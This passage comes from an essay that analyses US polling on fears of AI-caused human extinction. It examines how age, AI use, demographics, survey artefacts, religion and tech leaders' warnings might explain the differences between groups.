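Part of the age gap has little to do with AI. In 2023, 62% of people under 30 were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over. Younger people were also more likely to expect this to happen within ten years (30% against 13%). The difference in concern is about twice the difference in expectation, so younger people also seem to be more troubled by the idea of extinction, perhaps because they have more of their lives ahead of them.

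The 2026 results by age measure views of AI in general, and young people's views have become much more negative. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of a probability-based panel found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. That 17-point gap is well outside its 11-point margin of error. In YouGov's survey of March 2024, older people were much more negative than the young. Pew Research Center found a smaller change by June 2026, with young people becoming about as negative as the oldest group but not more so. Gallup also reports that attitudes have cooled most among young adults.

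This makes it unlikely that the young have stopped worrying about extinction, but the evidence is indirect, and general questions about AI gave the wrong age pattern in 2023. Younger people are also more optimistic than older people about some of AI's effects. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 45% of adults under 30 thought it likely that AI would bring economic gains for all, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Polls disagree about which age group is more pessimistic about jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation, while CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect fewer jobs.

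### Using AI and knowing about it

In the April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Younger people use AI more, so age must account for some of this 26-point gap, but it can't explain most of it. Even if the two groups had differed greatly in age, with 40% of frequent users under 30 and 5% aged 65 or over, compared with 10% and 35% of never-users, the rates of concern in the table above would produce a gap of only 9 points.

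People who say they know a lot about AI are also more worried. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 36% of all adults were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. If that group was about a sixth of the sample, its figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points.

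Learning about AI may give people reasons to fear it, or people who already fear it may read more about it. People who say they know a great deal about AI also may not know as much as they claim.

On general questions about AI, the relationship reverses. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to affect society positively and 27% negatively. Among all adults, 47% expected a negative effect. In Annenberg's survey a year later, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Palm and colleagues review research with similar findings, including German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit in it. People can find a tool useful and still suspect that a much more powerful version could be catastrophic.

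If use and knowledge affect worry about extinction, they should widen or narrow the gaps between groups that differ in them. The two August 2025 surveys by YouGov show how large those differences are:

| Group | Use AI at least weekly | Never use AI | Say they understand the issues around AI a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 35% | 27% | 68% |
| Women | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| White | 30% | 35% | 57% |
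| Black | 39% | 23% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 33% | 22% | 60% |
| Under $50,000 | 28% | 32% | 49% |
| $100,000 or more | 41% | 26% | 68% |

Men are 24 points more likely than women to say they understand AI, but only 8 points more likely to use it weekly. If weekly users were still 26 points more concerned about extinction than everyone else, that difference in use would make men about 2 points more concerned than women. This could explain a small part of why the general gender gap shrinks on extinction, since use would make men more optimistic about AI in general but more worried about extinction. Knowledge might explain more, because the difference in claimed understanding is larger, but men may also be readier to say they understand something.

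Differences in AI use explain little of the gaps by race or income. Black respondents were 12 points more likely than white respondents to have used AI. Based on Annenberg's 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users, this would make them about 3 points less negative about AI's effect on society, but the actual gap was 21 points. Greater use could support the privilege claim only for income, because richer people use AI more and were somewhat more likely to choose it from the list of causes. But the 13-point difference in weekly use accounts for only about 1 of the 6 points between the top and bottom income bands, after scaling down the effect of use because far fewer people chose AI from that list than said they were concerned in 2023.

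All of these estimates rely on the 2023 relationship, which may no longer hold. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old and frequent users were early adopters. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Because chatbot use is now so common, it distinguishes people less than it did in 2023.

### People who worry about everything

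In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine, and they made up more than a fifth of the 46% who were concerned about AI. Among the remaining respondents, 40% were concerned about AI.

People who worry about everything could also create a gap between groups. Suppose they make up 15% of one group and 5% of another, and that 40% of the remaining people in both groups worry about AI. Then 49% of the first group and 43% of the second will worry about AI, even though the groups don't differ on AI in particular.

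However, if a general tendency to worry explained the gaps by age and AI use, they should appear for every hazard, and they don't. YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. Frequent AI users and people who never use AI were also almost equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). About a third of the public wasn't concerned about them, so there was room for a difference. The age gap on AI also remained in August 2025, when people could pick only three causes and so couldn't choose everything. Nobody seems to have tested the gap by AI use this way.

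A related problem is that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. YouGov asks how concerned people are, "if at all", and offers as many unconcerned answers as concerned ones. The 2023 AIMS question was whether people agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, which is more prone to this bias. Agreeing by default is usually more common among people with less education, so it would tend to make poorer groups look more worried than they are, which would hide support for the privilege claim.

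Some respondents are probably joking or not reading the questions. In August 2025, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse as a likely cause of extinction, including 6% of people under 30 and none of those aged 65 and over. On the extreme assumption that everyone under 30 who chose zombies also chose AI, dropping them would lower the share of that age group choosing AI from 21% to 16% and halve the age gap.

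Religious belief may also give people a general expectation that the world will end. In Clearer Thinking's study, spirituality was the only trait notably correlated with worry about superintelligence. Palm and colleagues cite a study of Polish students in which strong believers seemed more prone to fear AI, but also one in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations.

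Religion can explain a gap between groups only if the groups differ in the relevant beliefs. On the August 2025 list, 11% of men and 12% of women chose a religious apocalypse, as did 13% of white and 10% of Black respondents. Hispanic respondents chose it least (4%) and chose AI most (20%). Republicans chose a religious apocalypse far more often than Democrats (19% against 5%), so religion is more likely to explain differences by party than by gender or race. But this is a narrow measure of religion, since many devout people don't expect an apocalypse soon.

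### Warnings from technology leaders

Defenders of the privilege claim have a good reply to nearly all of these polls. They can say that the public came to believe AI might kill everyone because a few powerful men said so and the press repeated it. If so, the polls show how far the worry has spread, but they are poor evidence that women or Black Americans arrived at it independently.

This is at least partly right. Most people cannot assess the risk themselves and must rely on someone else. But where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Most people who worried about the ozone layer in 1992 had got the idea, directly or indirectly, from a small number of atmospheric chemists, who were correct. The origin of a belief does affect how much the number of believers counts as evidence. If 46% of adults worry because they heard the same few warnings, their agreement adds almost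 no evidence beyond the warnings themselves.

Respondents' concern could also have come from films, as well as from the leaders. Films about machines that turn on humanity were popular long before any chief executive signed a statement, and a respondent thinking of *The Terminator* could have answered "very concerned" in any decade since the 1980s.

Experiments could measure the leaders' influence, but the existing ones do so only indirectly. In YouGov's randomised wording test of April 2023, support for a pause in AI development was 4 points higher when the question mentioned the technology leaders' letter. That difference is well within the margin of error, and YouGov didn't test whether mentioning the letter changed worry about extinction. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. This shows that news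 coverage can change opinion, at least briefly, but not whether a warning works better when it comes from a technology leader.

Polls taken before and after the warnings show little sign of a lasting effect in 2023. In YouGov's polls, concern was at 46% in April, the month before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 43% in November. The margin of error on that change is about 3 points, so a lasting rise of more than a point is unlikely. Concern could still have risen and fallen back between the two polls. The April poll also isn't a clean baseline, because the open letter calling for a pause had already made the news.

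The warnings of September 2026 were louder, and worry does seem to have been higher that autumn than in earlier years. But YouGov found that concern had risen since 2023 among liberals and not among conservatives, so if leaders' warnings caused the rise, they persuaded only one side. That would be broadly consistent with Kahan and colleagues' argument that people trust warnings from those who share their values. But liberals may have become more worried for some other reason, such as a growing dislike of the technology industry.

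In a better experiment, researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to different speakers such as a chief executive, a university scientist and a nurse, and give one group no warning. They would then ask every group YouGov's extinction question. With enough respondents, the experiment could also show whether affluent white men are easier to persuade than other people when the speaker is an affluent white man.
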